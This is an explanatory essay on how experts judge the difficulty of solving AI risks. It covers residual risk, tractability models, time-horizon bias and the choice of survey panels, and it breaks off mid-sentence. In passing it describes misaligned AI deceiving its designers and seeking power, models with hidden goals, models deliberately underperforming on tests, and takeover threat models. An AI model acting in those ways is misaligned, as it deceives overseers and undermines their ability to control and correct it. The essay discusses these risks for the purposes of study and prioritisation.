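# How experts judge the difficulty of solving AI risks, and whether time horizon biases them

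## What it means to call an AI risk hard to solve

Artificial intelligence (AI) poses many kinds of risk, including fraud, discrimination, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Governments, companies and charitable funders cannot work on all of them at once, so they ask experts which ones need attention first, and the experts answer in surveys, on panels and in essays. Each answer includes a judgement of difficulty, meaning how much work, time or luck it would take to reduce a risk to an acceptable level. People often confuse difficulty with how likely a risk is, how bad it would be, how much extra money would help and how urgent it is.

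A single risk, the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, is enough to show how the five differ. It covers both criminals who write malware with an AI system's help and terrorists who use one to design a biological weapon. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about this risk and 23 others. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

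Likelihood is the chance that a given harm happens. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, on the assumption that organisations and governments simply carry on as they do now. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and here the average rating was 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest of the 24. (That average already has likelihood mixed into it, since it comes from the same 100 points.)

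Saeri and colleagues did not ask about difficulty, but they came close with a second scenario, in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. In that scenario, the 21% figure fell to 12%. This 12% is the residual risk, meaning the risk that experts think would remain after the stated countermeasures. A large residual risk suggests a hard problem but doesn't measure how hard, because it doesn't show how much more effort would remove the rest.

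Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra money or effort would produce. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists in technical AI safety and security whether about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances in areas they knew. Tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks scored 4.25 out of 5, though only four people rated them. The specialists considered eight areas highly important but not tractable with that much funding, including work on access control and on the integrity of software and hardware supply chains. Some parts of a risk can therefore be much more tractable than others.

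Urgency is how much is lost by starting work later rather than now, and none of the figures so far measures it. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that the eight stubborn areas need larger programmes lasting many years. If they were right, the problems on which $10 million makes little difference may be the ones to start on early.

Risks also rank differently depending on which judgement the experts make, so saying that they "prioritise" a risk is not very informative unless the judgement is specified. False or misleading information came close to weapons and cyberattacks in average severity, at 3.44, but the panel gave it only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, dropped to 7% once the experts assumed pragmatic countermeasures, while the estimate for environmental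 harm stayed at 12%. Overreliance on AI systems ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts for their three greatest concerns.

### Near-term harm and long-term risk

Near-term harm is harm from AI systems that exist now or that experts expect within a few years. Examples include fraud, as when a criminal uses AI to impersonate a trusted person and take money, and discrimination, as when a system treats people unequally because of race or gender. Long-term risk is harm expected from much more capable future systems. The standard example is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, perhaps by deceiving them and seeking power, until people can no longer control it. Another long-term risk is extreme concentration of power, in which the few who own the most capable systems might gain power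 over everyone else that nobody could later undo.

Time horizon is a separate notion. It is the time between an expert's judgement and either the harm or the date named in the question. Saeri and colleagues gave all 24 risks the same five-year horizon, so their panel judged both discrimination and misalignment by what might happen before the end of 2030.

Researchers have long divided into camps by which of the two kinds of risk they study. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and traced the futurists back to the beginnings of the field. Early AI researchers such as I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon think at a human level, and Good warned in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence.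 The predictions of human-level machines failed, and a slump known as the AI winter followed. Most researchers turned to narrow systems built for particular tasks, and many came to feel that talking about human-level machines would damage their reputations.

Two developments made the quarrel public in the 2010s. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, began to produce striking results, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that might escape human control. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, soon compared worry about an existential threat to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. In 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that this worry distracted from problems such as the racism and sexism already built into algorithms.

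Baum also explained each side's reasoning. Many futurists believe that all lives count equally, including those of people not yet born, so they conclude that even a small chance of a catastrophe decades or centuries away outweighs most present problems. Presentists want to work on actual systems and distrust claims that nobody can test. Baum found it ironic that futurists invoke equality to prioritise the far future over racial bias, when opposition to racial bias rests on the same principle.

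Difficulty plays little part in these arguments. The futurist case rests on severity and the number of people a catastrophe would affect. Crawford's complaint was about priorities and who suffers now. Ng came closest to discussing difficulty when he argued that nobody can work productively today on so distant a problem, but that is a claim about tractability. A problem on which nobody can yet make progress might turn out to be easy once the relevant systems exist.

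Others have argued that the division itself is a mistake. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, pointed out that policies, research directions and collaborations set up for present problems could strongly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on present problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, proposed that existing AI, without human-level intelligence, can already raise the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover, for instance by feeding an arms race between states. They did not measure these causal pathways, but if their hypothesis holds, some near-term harms and long-term risks are stages of the same process.

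The tone has also softened in places. AlgorithmWatch, which focuses on present harms, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously. It objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives while highly capable models already need governing.

### What "near" and "long" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four things, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI system is (capability), how far into the future the consequences reach (impact), how well people understand the problem (certainty), and how large the harm could be (extremity). Issues called near-term tend to involve current systems, immediate consequences and fairly well-understood problems, whereas those called long-term tend to involve advanced systems, speculative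 problems and enormous potential harm.

The bundles make it easy to overlook cases that do not fit them. For example, an algorithm in use today may entrench an injustice for generations, combining current capability with very long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers had neglected such questions because neither camp saw them as its own.

The labels also lead people to mistake what they disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warning by citing survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides differed over how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem then, which a debate about dates could not settle. Dates do affect urgency, because someone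 who expects a sudden leap in AI capabilities within a few years has more reason to prepare now than someone who expects slow progress and time to fix today's problems first.

A horizon effect is a change in judged difficulty caused by time horizon alone, with the problem otherwise the same. A survey in which experts rated loss of control as harder to solve than algorithmic discrimination would not be enough to show one. The two problems differ in capability, certainty and extremity as well as time horizon, and any of these could actually make a problem harder.

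### The labels have moved

Baum (2016) described the two camps for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and wrote that superintelligent machines "may be decades or centuries away", but ten years later some experts in long-term risk were talking about months.

The clearest case is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers and that made ChatGPT possible. In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines for advanced AI as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and said in a statement that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 10 September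 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

The fuller text of the statement, quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, gives the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and "the continued difficulty of alignment" as the reasons for his alarm. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. His alarm therefore depends on judgements about both timing and difficulty. If alignment were easy, fast progress would worry him much less.

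In a lecture that November, Christiano (2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) said the risk of AI takeover was high within three years and meaningful within six to twelve months. He added that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports a number, and that any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion". The blogger thezvi (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*) remarked that the world Christiano described was close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

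Paul Christiano's forecast for the full automation of AI research ranged from several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, so his alarm does not settle when the danger will arrive. The AI researcher and author Gary Marcus sees no credible short-term scenario for human extinction, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, although extinction is a narrower outcome than the loss of control that Christiano had in mind. The term "long-term risk" still identifies a kind of risk by the capability of the system involved, but it is no longer a reliable guide to timing, because experts now disagree about whether that risk is decades away or less than a year away.

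### Bias and random error

Experts' judgements of difficulty can be wrong because of random error or bias. With random error, some experts guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes tend to cancel out when averaged. Bias shifts the experts' judgements in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it.

Agreement among experts is evidence that their random errors are small, but not evidence about whether they are biased. Suppose a risk would take ten years of work to reduce to an acceptable level. If five experts estimate 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 years, their average is exactly right even though they disagree widely. If another five estimate 14, 15, 15, 15 and 16 years, they agree closely, but their average is five years too high.

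In symbols, write the answer of expert $i$ as

$$x_i = D + b + e_i$$

where $D$ is the true difficulty, $b$ is the bias that the experts share and $e_i$ is the expert's own random error. If the individual errors are independent and have a typical size $\sigma$, the random error in the average of $n$ experts has a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk for Saeri and colleagues. Other things being equal, random error would be about 2.2 times as large with 34 raters as with 163, but $b$ would be the same with a thousand.

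Their study has likely sources of both noise and bias. They described the "pragmatic" countermeasures only briefly, so different experts may have pictured different policies, and they acknowledge that this adds noise to comparisons between the two scenarios. They also warn that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may worry more about it than other experts do, a bias that recruiting more volunteers would not remove. They warn too that raters may find it easier to picture a catastrophe from a security failure than one from a gradual social change. This is a bigger problem for a ranking, because a bias can change the order of the risks only if it affects some of them more than others.

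An expert overstates the difficulty of a risk by saying that reducing it to the stated acceptable level would take more work, time or luck than it actually would, and understates it by saying it would take less. A funder who believes an overstatement may give up on a solvable problem, and one who believes an understatement may start too late or stop too soon. Misjudging difficulty is different from misjudging likelihood. An expert could greatly exaggerate the chance that an AI system will escape control and still be right about how much work it would take to prevent that.

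This raises two separate questions. The first is whether experts' judgements of difficulty are accurate, meaning close to the effort that the risks turn out to require. The second is whether time horizon distorts those judgements, so that the same problem looks harder or easier merely because it is expected sooner or further in the future. Experts could be badly wrong about difficulty for reasons unrelated to time horizon. They could also be right on average across all risks while overstating the difficulty of distant ones and understating that of near ones, or the reverse.

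## Choosing a measure of difficulty

Nobody can check a judgement of difficulty or compare it with another without knowing its unit. An expert asked "How hard is this risk to solve?" may think of researchers' salaries, years, or the chance that no solution exists. There are at least five more specific ways to ask the question, and the answers can differ for the same problem.

### Ratings, residual risk and tractability

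The quickest question is how hard a problem is compared with other problems, say from 1 (much easier) to 5 (much harder). If expert $i$ gives problem $j$ the rating $r_{ij}$, its relative difficulty for that expert is

$$r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the expert's average rating over the whole list. Experts can answer in seconds and need no figures for budgets or dates. The price is that the answers give only an order, since "much harder" may mean twice the work to one expert and a thousand times the work to another. They also depend on the rest of the list. If researchers solve two easy problems and the surveyor drops them, the average rises and every remaining problem looks easier, although nothing about it has changed.

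The breadth of each problem matters too. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. "Combating malaria" looks more promising than "global health" because it leaves out the less promising diseases, and someone could redraw a problem's boundaries to get the score they wanted. A survey that lists "misalignment" next to "voice-cloning fraud against banks" has the same flaw, because the first problem is much broader than the second.

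Surveyors who want a number with a meaning of its own can use residual risk and ask for two probabilities, one with countermeasures and one without:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{harm with countermeasures})}{P(\text{harm without them})}$$

A ratio near 1 means the countermeasures barely help, and a ratio near 0 means they almost remove the risk. Both probabilities come from the two scenarios in the Delphi study of 24 risks. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the wording.

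Two risks can fall by the same number of percentage points but have different ratios. The panel in Saeri and colleagues' study expected countermeasures to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident) from 21.5% to 12%, and the chance from competitive dynamics from 16.6% to 7%. Both estimates fall by about 9.5 points, but the ratios are 0.56 and 0.42, so the panel expected countermeasures to remove a larger share of the risk from competitive dynamics.

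Saeri and colleagues found the biggest falls among the risks that started highest. They suggested that experts may think those risks easier to reduce, that countermeasures may already be under way, or that a high figure may have more room to fall. Their design could not separate these explanations. Dividing each fall by the starting figure partly corrects for the third, but not for the other two.

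$\rho$ also depends on the strength of the countermeasures, so a ratio of 0.9 may mean that the risk is hard to reduce or that the countermeasures are weak. Saeri and colleagues considered specifying the effort, for instance as a share of GDP, but feared that experts would anchor on a number whose practical meaning they could not judge. The average of the experts' ratios can also differ from the ratio of their average probabilities. Suppose that one expert expects countermeasures to lower a risk from 40% to 20% and another expects them to leave it at 2%. Their ratios are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75, but the ratio of their average probabilities is 0.52, because the expert who gives higher probabilities has more influence on those averages.

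Tractability brings in resources. 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem we would expect to solve if we doubled the direct effort on it. As a formula,

$$T = \frac{\text{percentage of the problem solved}}{\text{percentage increase in resources}}$$

so a problem of which a doubling would solve 10% has a tractability of 0.1. A 10% chance of solving all of it counts the same as a certain reduction by 10%. On the organisation's scoring table, 100% earns 8 points, 10% earns 6 and 1% earns 4, with every two points standing for a factor of ten.

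Funders invented this measure to decide where to put the next dollar. According to the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed the underlying framework around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt quantified it in late 2014. 80,000 Hours scored solvability by qualitative judgement before it adopted the doubling question (*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 2017). Because the measure was designed for choosing where the next dollar goes, it covers only the next step, which is its main weakness. A doubling may mean ten extra researchers for one problem and ten thousand for another, and a problem with a tractability of 0.1 may be nearly finished or barely begun.

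### When even the order of magnitude is unknown

An expert can't say what a doubling would achieve without some idea of how much work the whole problem takes. For research problems, they may have no such idea. In essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt gave the examples of an economical fusion reactor and the Goldbach conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but someone could estimate the cost fairly well.

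He assumed that each problem has a threshold $D$. Once people have spent $D$ resources on the problem it is completely solved, and before that it is not solved at all. Nobody knows $D$, so an expert spreads probability over its possible values. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep uncertainty is that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, holds more than 30% of the probability. He then proposed a simple approximation in which every order of magnitude is equally likely, from $x$, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, up to $y$, the most that the problem could need. The chance of success by the time people have spent $z$ is then

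$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\log(z/x)}{\log(y/x)}$$

Suppose that the effort needed lies somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. That is three orders of magnitude, each with a probability of one third (a little more certainty than the 30% test allows). Researchers have already spent 1,000 researcher-years without success. The next doubling takes the total to 2,000, and the chance that it solves the problem is

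$$\frac{\log_{10}(2{,}000/1{,}000)}{\log_{10}(1{,}000{,}000/1{,}000)} = \frac{0.301}{3} \approx 10\%$$

If the doubling fails, the expert rules out everything below 2,000 and spreads the probability over the remaining range. The chance of success in the next doubling after $z$ is therefore $0.301/\log_{10}(y/z)$, or 15% after 10,000 researcher-years of failure and 30% after 100,000. The chance rises because the model assumes a solution will come before 1,000,000 researcher-years, and fewer doublings remain before that limit. Each doubling also takes more researcher-years than the one before, so the chance that a single extra researcher-year solves the problem falls from about one in 6,900 at the start to about one in 230,000 after 100,000. Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and gives every doubling the same chance of success.

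The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) uses this kind of model to argue that most problems anyone bothers to analyse should be within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved each time the resources spent on it double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and few soluble problems seem that hard. Problems ten times more tractable than the baseline, which a single doubling would solve, are also rare.

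That makes tractability an insensitive measure of difficulty. Raising the upper limit in the example from a million researcher-years to a billion lowers the chance that the next doubling solves the problem only from 10% to 5%. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt called this fortunate, because a funder can guess badly about the total effort and still get the value of the next dollar roughly right. But it is a drawback for someone who wants to know how hard a problem is, because two experts whose worst cases differ by a factor of a thousand will report similar tractability.

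The equal-odds assumption fails when people have information about the problem that the model leaves out. Cotton-Barratt described a task that combines an unknown part with 1,000 units of routine work. The task can't be finished with less than 1,000 units, and the probability of success may be concentrated just above that. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the probability is concentrated there instead. A problem may also be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and an expert who gives it only an even chance of being soluble has to halve the 10%. Or it may be possible but far out of reach, like sending people to other stars, in which case the next doubling of effort has almost no chance of solving it.

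One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* used COVID-19 vaccines as a counterexample. When the disease emerged, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for developing a vaccine and getting it to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Another commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation to give money to, so the first doublings of funding there might have achieved nothing. The post excludes problems that shrink in proportion to the work, such as a heap of rubbish in a back garden.

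Much of the work on near-term harm is more like clearing the heap of rubbish than proving the Goldbach conjecture. Training bank staff to recognise cloned voices reduces fraud gradually, and criminals adapt, so there may be no $D$ at which the problem is permanently solved. The model fits the search for a new method better, whether the harm is near-term or distant.

### Deadlines and necessary steps

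Surveyors can also ask for the probability that a problem is solved by a given date. If $R(t)$ is the total effort that people will have spent by date $t$, the answer is

$$P(D \le R(t))$$

Events can later prove forecasts of this measure right or wrong, which is a major advantage, but the forecasts combine beliefs about difficulty with beliefs about effort. Cotton-Barratt showed that in his model, if total spending grows by a constant fraction $f$ each year, the yearly chance of success stays at $\log(1+f)/\log(y/z)$ until spending reaches the upper limit.

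Two experts can agree on how hard a problem is and still give different chances of solving it within ten years. If both accept the example above, with 1,000 researcher-years spent and up to a million needed, an expert who expects the total spent to grow by 10% a year would give a 14% chance, while one who expects 40% growth would give 49%. A later deadline would also raise both figures without making the problem any easier, so comparing a near date with a distant one cannot by itself reveal a horizon effect.

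A large problem may be easier to judge in pieces. Suppose that a solution needs $n$ steps, and that step $k$ succeeds with probability $q_k$ once the earlier steps have succeeded. Then

$$P(\text{solved}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

and the difficulty of step $k$ is its chance of failing, $1 - q_k$. The surveyor asks an expert: "If everything before this has worked, how likely is this step to fail?" Specialists can then stick to the part they know. But the failure rate of one step is only a lower limit for the whole. Five steps that each fail 10% of the time give an overall failure rate of 41%.

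The choice of step can also mislead. Cotton-Barratt noted that one sub-question may carry almost all the difficulty of a problem, in which case answering the others helps very little. A surveyor who asks about an easy step will get a reassuring number even when the problem is far from solved. A surveyor may also treat a step as necessary when the problem can be solved without it. If testers could catch a dangerous AI system from its behaviour alone, they would not need to understand its internal workings.

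### Two invented problems

Suppose cloned voices give a country a 20% chance of a major banking fraud in the next five years. A law requiring banks to call customers back before large transfers would cut this to 4%. Banks already spend heavily on software that detects cloned voices, and doubling all current effort would remove only 2% of the problem.

Now imagine that AI models may have hidden goals, with a 20% chance of serious harm over the same period. The available safeguards would reduce that chance only to 16%, because nobody has a reliable way to find such goals. But only a few dozen people are looking for a way, and doubling their number would give a 10% chance of a complete solution.

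The fraud is much easier than the hidden goals when judged by residual risk, with a ratio of 0.2 against 0.8. The hidden goals are easier when judged by tractability, since a doubling solves 10% of that problem in expectation, against 2% for the fraud. One expert could believe all four figures without contradiction. Residual risk is the relevant measure for a legislator who can impose the call-back rule, and tractability is the relevant one for a foundation with money for researchers. But a study that used only one measure might report that long-term risks are harder than near-term ones, or that they are easier, simply because of the measure it chose.

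### What counts as solving alignment

Even a good formula fails if experts have different problems in mind, which is especially likely when they are asked about "solving alignment." Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguished three things that researchers mean by alignment. Task reliability means that an AI system does what its users or developers want, for example by following instructions without making up facts. Social judiciousness means that a system does not create or worsen harmful trends in the society that uses it. Takeover avoidance means that a very capable future system does not pursue ends that people would reject, perhaps while hiding those ends.

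A system can pass one test and fail another. A recommendation engine that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, is reliable at its task but may also foster addiction or political polarisation. Jha and colleagues also argued that work on one ideal can set back another. Reducing a model's false statements limits misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which worries researchers who fear an AI takeover. A model that is more aware of its own situation might be better able to deliberately underperform on tests.

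How often such conflicts happen is unknown. Jha and colleagues gave examples and arguments but left the rates to future experiments, and they accepted that some work, such as filtering the training data, can serve several ideals at once. Even if conflicts are rare, experts with different ideals in mind are judging the difficulty of different tasks. An expert who means task reliability can point to models that already follow instructions, whereas one who means takeover avoidance has no superhuman system to test anything on. Averaging their ratings would not measure the difficulty of either task. Part of their disagreement would come from time horizon, since one is judging present systems and the other future ones.

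Some polls from June 2026 show the confusion. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked forum readers how far they agreed with several statements, in order to plan research at their organisation, CaML. They invited complaints about ambiguous wording and received many.

One statement was that "robust alignment" requires intervention during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Michael Dickens replied that this was the wrong question because he expected no current approach to work. Brazilek explained that Dickens's view counted as disagreement, as did the view that training after pretraining is sufficient. The "disagree" end of the scale therefore included both people who think existing methods can work and people who think nobody has a workable method, although their views on difficulty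 are nearly opposite.

Tidmarsh described "robust alignment" as "deliberately vague", to include each respondent's own view of how hard alignment is. That makes the term circular as a measure of difficulty, though it may be reasonable for a quick survey of opinion. Another respondent, Dawn Drescher, had pointed out that people interested in decision theory usually use "alignment" to mean something sophisticated and very hard, while others just mean an AI that acts like a well-intentioned person. Max Clarke said "partially aligned" had no meaning in the statement that used it, and Peter McCluskey could not tell how broadly to read "specific values". Because the commenters chose to speak up, readers can't infer from Brazilek and colleagues' paper how common such misreadings are. The misreadings would have gone unnoticed in a survey with no room for comments.

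### A checklist for the question

Before sending out a question about difficulty, the surveyor should be able to find the answers to these in its text:

- What is the target state? The question should say which system must do or avoid what, in which setting, and how an observer could tell. Jha and colleagues ask much the same of researchers, who in their view should state what they are aligning and to what standard.
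- What resources may the expert assume? Give a number of researcher-years or dollars, and say whether it includes work already done.
- What is the deadline? Use a calendar date, and keep it the same for all the problems under comparison unless the effect of the date is what the survey is about.
- Who acts? A problem may be easy for a government that can pass a law and hard for a single company. The expert also has to know whether to take the action for granted or to estimate whether it will happen.

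"How hard is it to solve alignment?" meets none of these conditions. This question meets all four: "Suppose AI developers spend 2,000 more researcher-years on finding hidden goals in AI models between now and the end of 2031, and no new laws compel them to do anything else. How likely is it that by then an independent tester with full access to a leading model could detect a planted hidden goal in at least 95 of 100 trials?"

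This question covers only a small part of alignment, and a surveyor would need several like it to cover more. But experts could answer it whether they think an AI takeover is absurd or expect one within a year. Asking it again with 4,000 researcher-years would show how much experts think the extra effort would help.

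## Choosing the experts

To judge how hard an AI risk is to reduce, a person needs to know how the technology works, how well the available countermeasures perform, and whether companies and governments would use them. Few people know all of this, so researchers running a survey have to choose among groups that each know part of it. People's reasons for joining a group may also affect how difficult they say the risk is to reduce.

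### What each group knows

Researchers who publish machine-learning papers know from experience which technical problems can be solved with effort and which methods fail outside the laboratory. Most of them have never worked on preventing an AI system from escaping human control, and few have tried to get a law passed. People who run surveys like this group because they can use a list of papers to invite thousands of researchers without first asking what they think about risk.

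*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) used such a list. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. In their own words, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, came up in 3.4% of answers. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

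A researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction may still worry most about misinformation, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that the other 97% dismiss the danger. The team also counted four related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3%, these add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers may be in more than one category. The main coder acknowledged in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The answers also don't measure difficulty, since someone may worry most about misinformation because it is hard to stop or because it is already happening.

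People who expect a technology to go badly are less likely to make a career of it, so machine-learning authors may understate the difficulty of solving AI risks. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of respondents said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey.

Alignment researchers know most about the attempts to prevent loss of control and why those attempts have failed. Selection probably biases them toward thinking the problem is hard, since few people devote a career to a problem they consider easy. However, people who conclude that alignment is hopeless may leave the field, which would partly offset this bias.

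*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers. Nearly all had found the survey through a post on LessWrong, a forum where alignment is a popular topic, and the company AE Studio donated $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. The respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This question measures difficulty more directly than a question about worries does, but the answer also depends on when AGI arrives and how many people work on the problem. The respondents were also less experienced than the word "expert" suggests. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field.

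A February 2026 poll surveyed a more senior group, the attendees of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Yet they leaned slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on takeover by misaligned AI, and strongly towards spending more on preventing people from seizing power with AI's help. Those who expected AGI later accounted for almost all of the preference for spending less on misaligned AI. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had recommended essays that promoted work on preventing people from seizing power. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. A group can evidently be very concerned about a risk without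 wanting to spend more on it, and surveyors who want independent answers should collect them before recommending any reading.

Researchers of present harms know who complains after a system goes into use, what audits find, and whether a new rule changes a company's behaviour. This is the best available knowledge of how hard fraud or discrimination is to solve. But those who study a harm for years have usually picked one that the obvious remedies did not fix, so they may overstate how hard such harms are to solve in general. The evidence on this group is also the thinnest. O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI in their sample but gave no separate results for that group.

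Many people who put present harms first also object to being asked about extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he later regretted taking part because he thought vague talk of extinction distracted from more urgent problems. If people who share his view decline to take part, the researchers of present harms who do answer will be unusually willing to take long-term risks seriously.

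Security and policy practitioners know about institutions. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 for a completed survey. About 87% of the respondents had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. When asked what was missing from the defence against AI threats, respondents most often chose speed of response (59%) and legal and regulatory frameworks (48%). A machine-learning author might not have thought of these as part of the problem.

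The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Another question, more closely related to difficulty, asked whether operators could detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Of those who answered, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. This was one of the optional cybersecurity questions for people with relevant expertise, so probably far fewer than 111 people answered it.

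The practitioners' knowledge of the technical part of the problem may be second-hand. Many complained that the government lacks technical experts and depends on industry claims that it cannot check. Nineteen of them also gave dates in an impossible order when they forecast advanced AI, for instance by giving an earlier year for a 90% chance than for a 50% chance. These errors are a reason to be careful with their probabilities, though not to ignore their views on institutions.

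Some 70% of the practitioners asked in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. The paper quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who found this more agreement than she usually hears from people who build biological AI models or work in laboratories. She was comparing a survey with her own conversations, so this is only weak evidence that the groups differ. But people far from laboratory work may agree because they have read the same reports.

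### Does knowledge raise concern?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for a link between how well people understand AI and how much they worry about it. If better understanding caused the worry, a surveyor would have a reason to trust the more worried experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

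Many of the experts barely knew the safety ideas. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (21% knew it fairly well or well, which the abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.) Those who knew the safety ideas tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. That statement is nearly a judgement of difficulty, since anyone who accepts it thinks that keeping control is easy.

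Field concluded that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data fit the opposite explanation equally well, that people who already worry about AI read more about it. The correlation between familiarity and concern alone therefore doesn't show that the concern is justified. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so at most one kind of knowledge could raise concern.

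The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A handful of people could have produced most of it. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and most came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. When a small group with share $p$ differs from everyone else by $\Delta_1$ on one scale and $\Delta_2$ on another, the difference between the groups contributes

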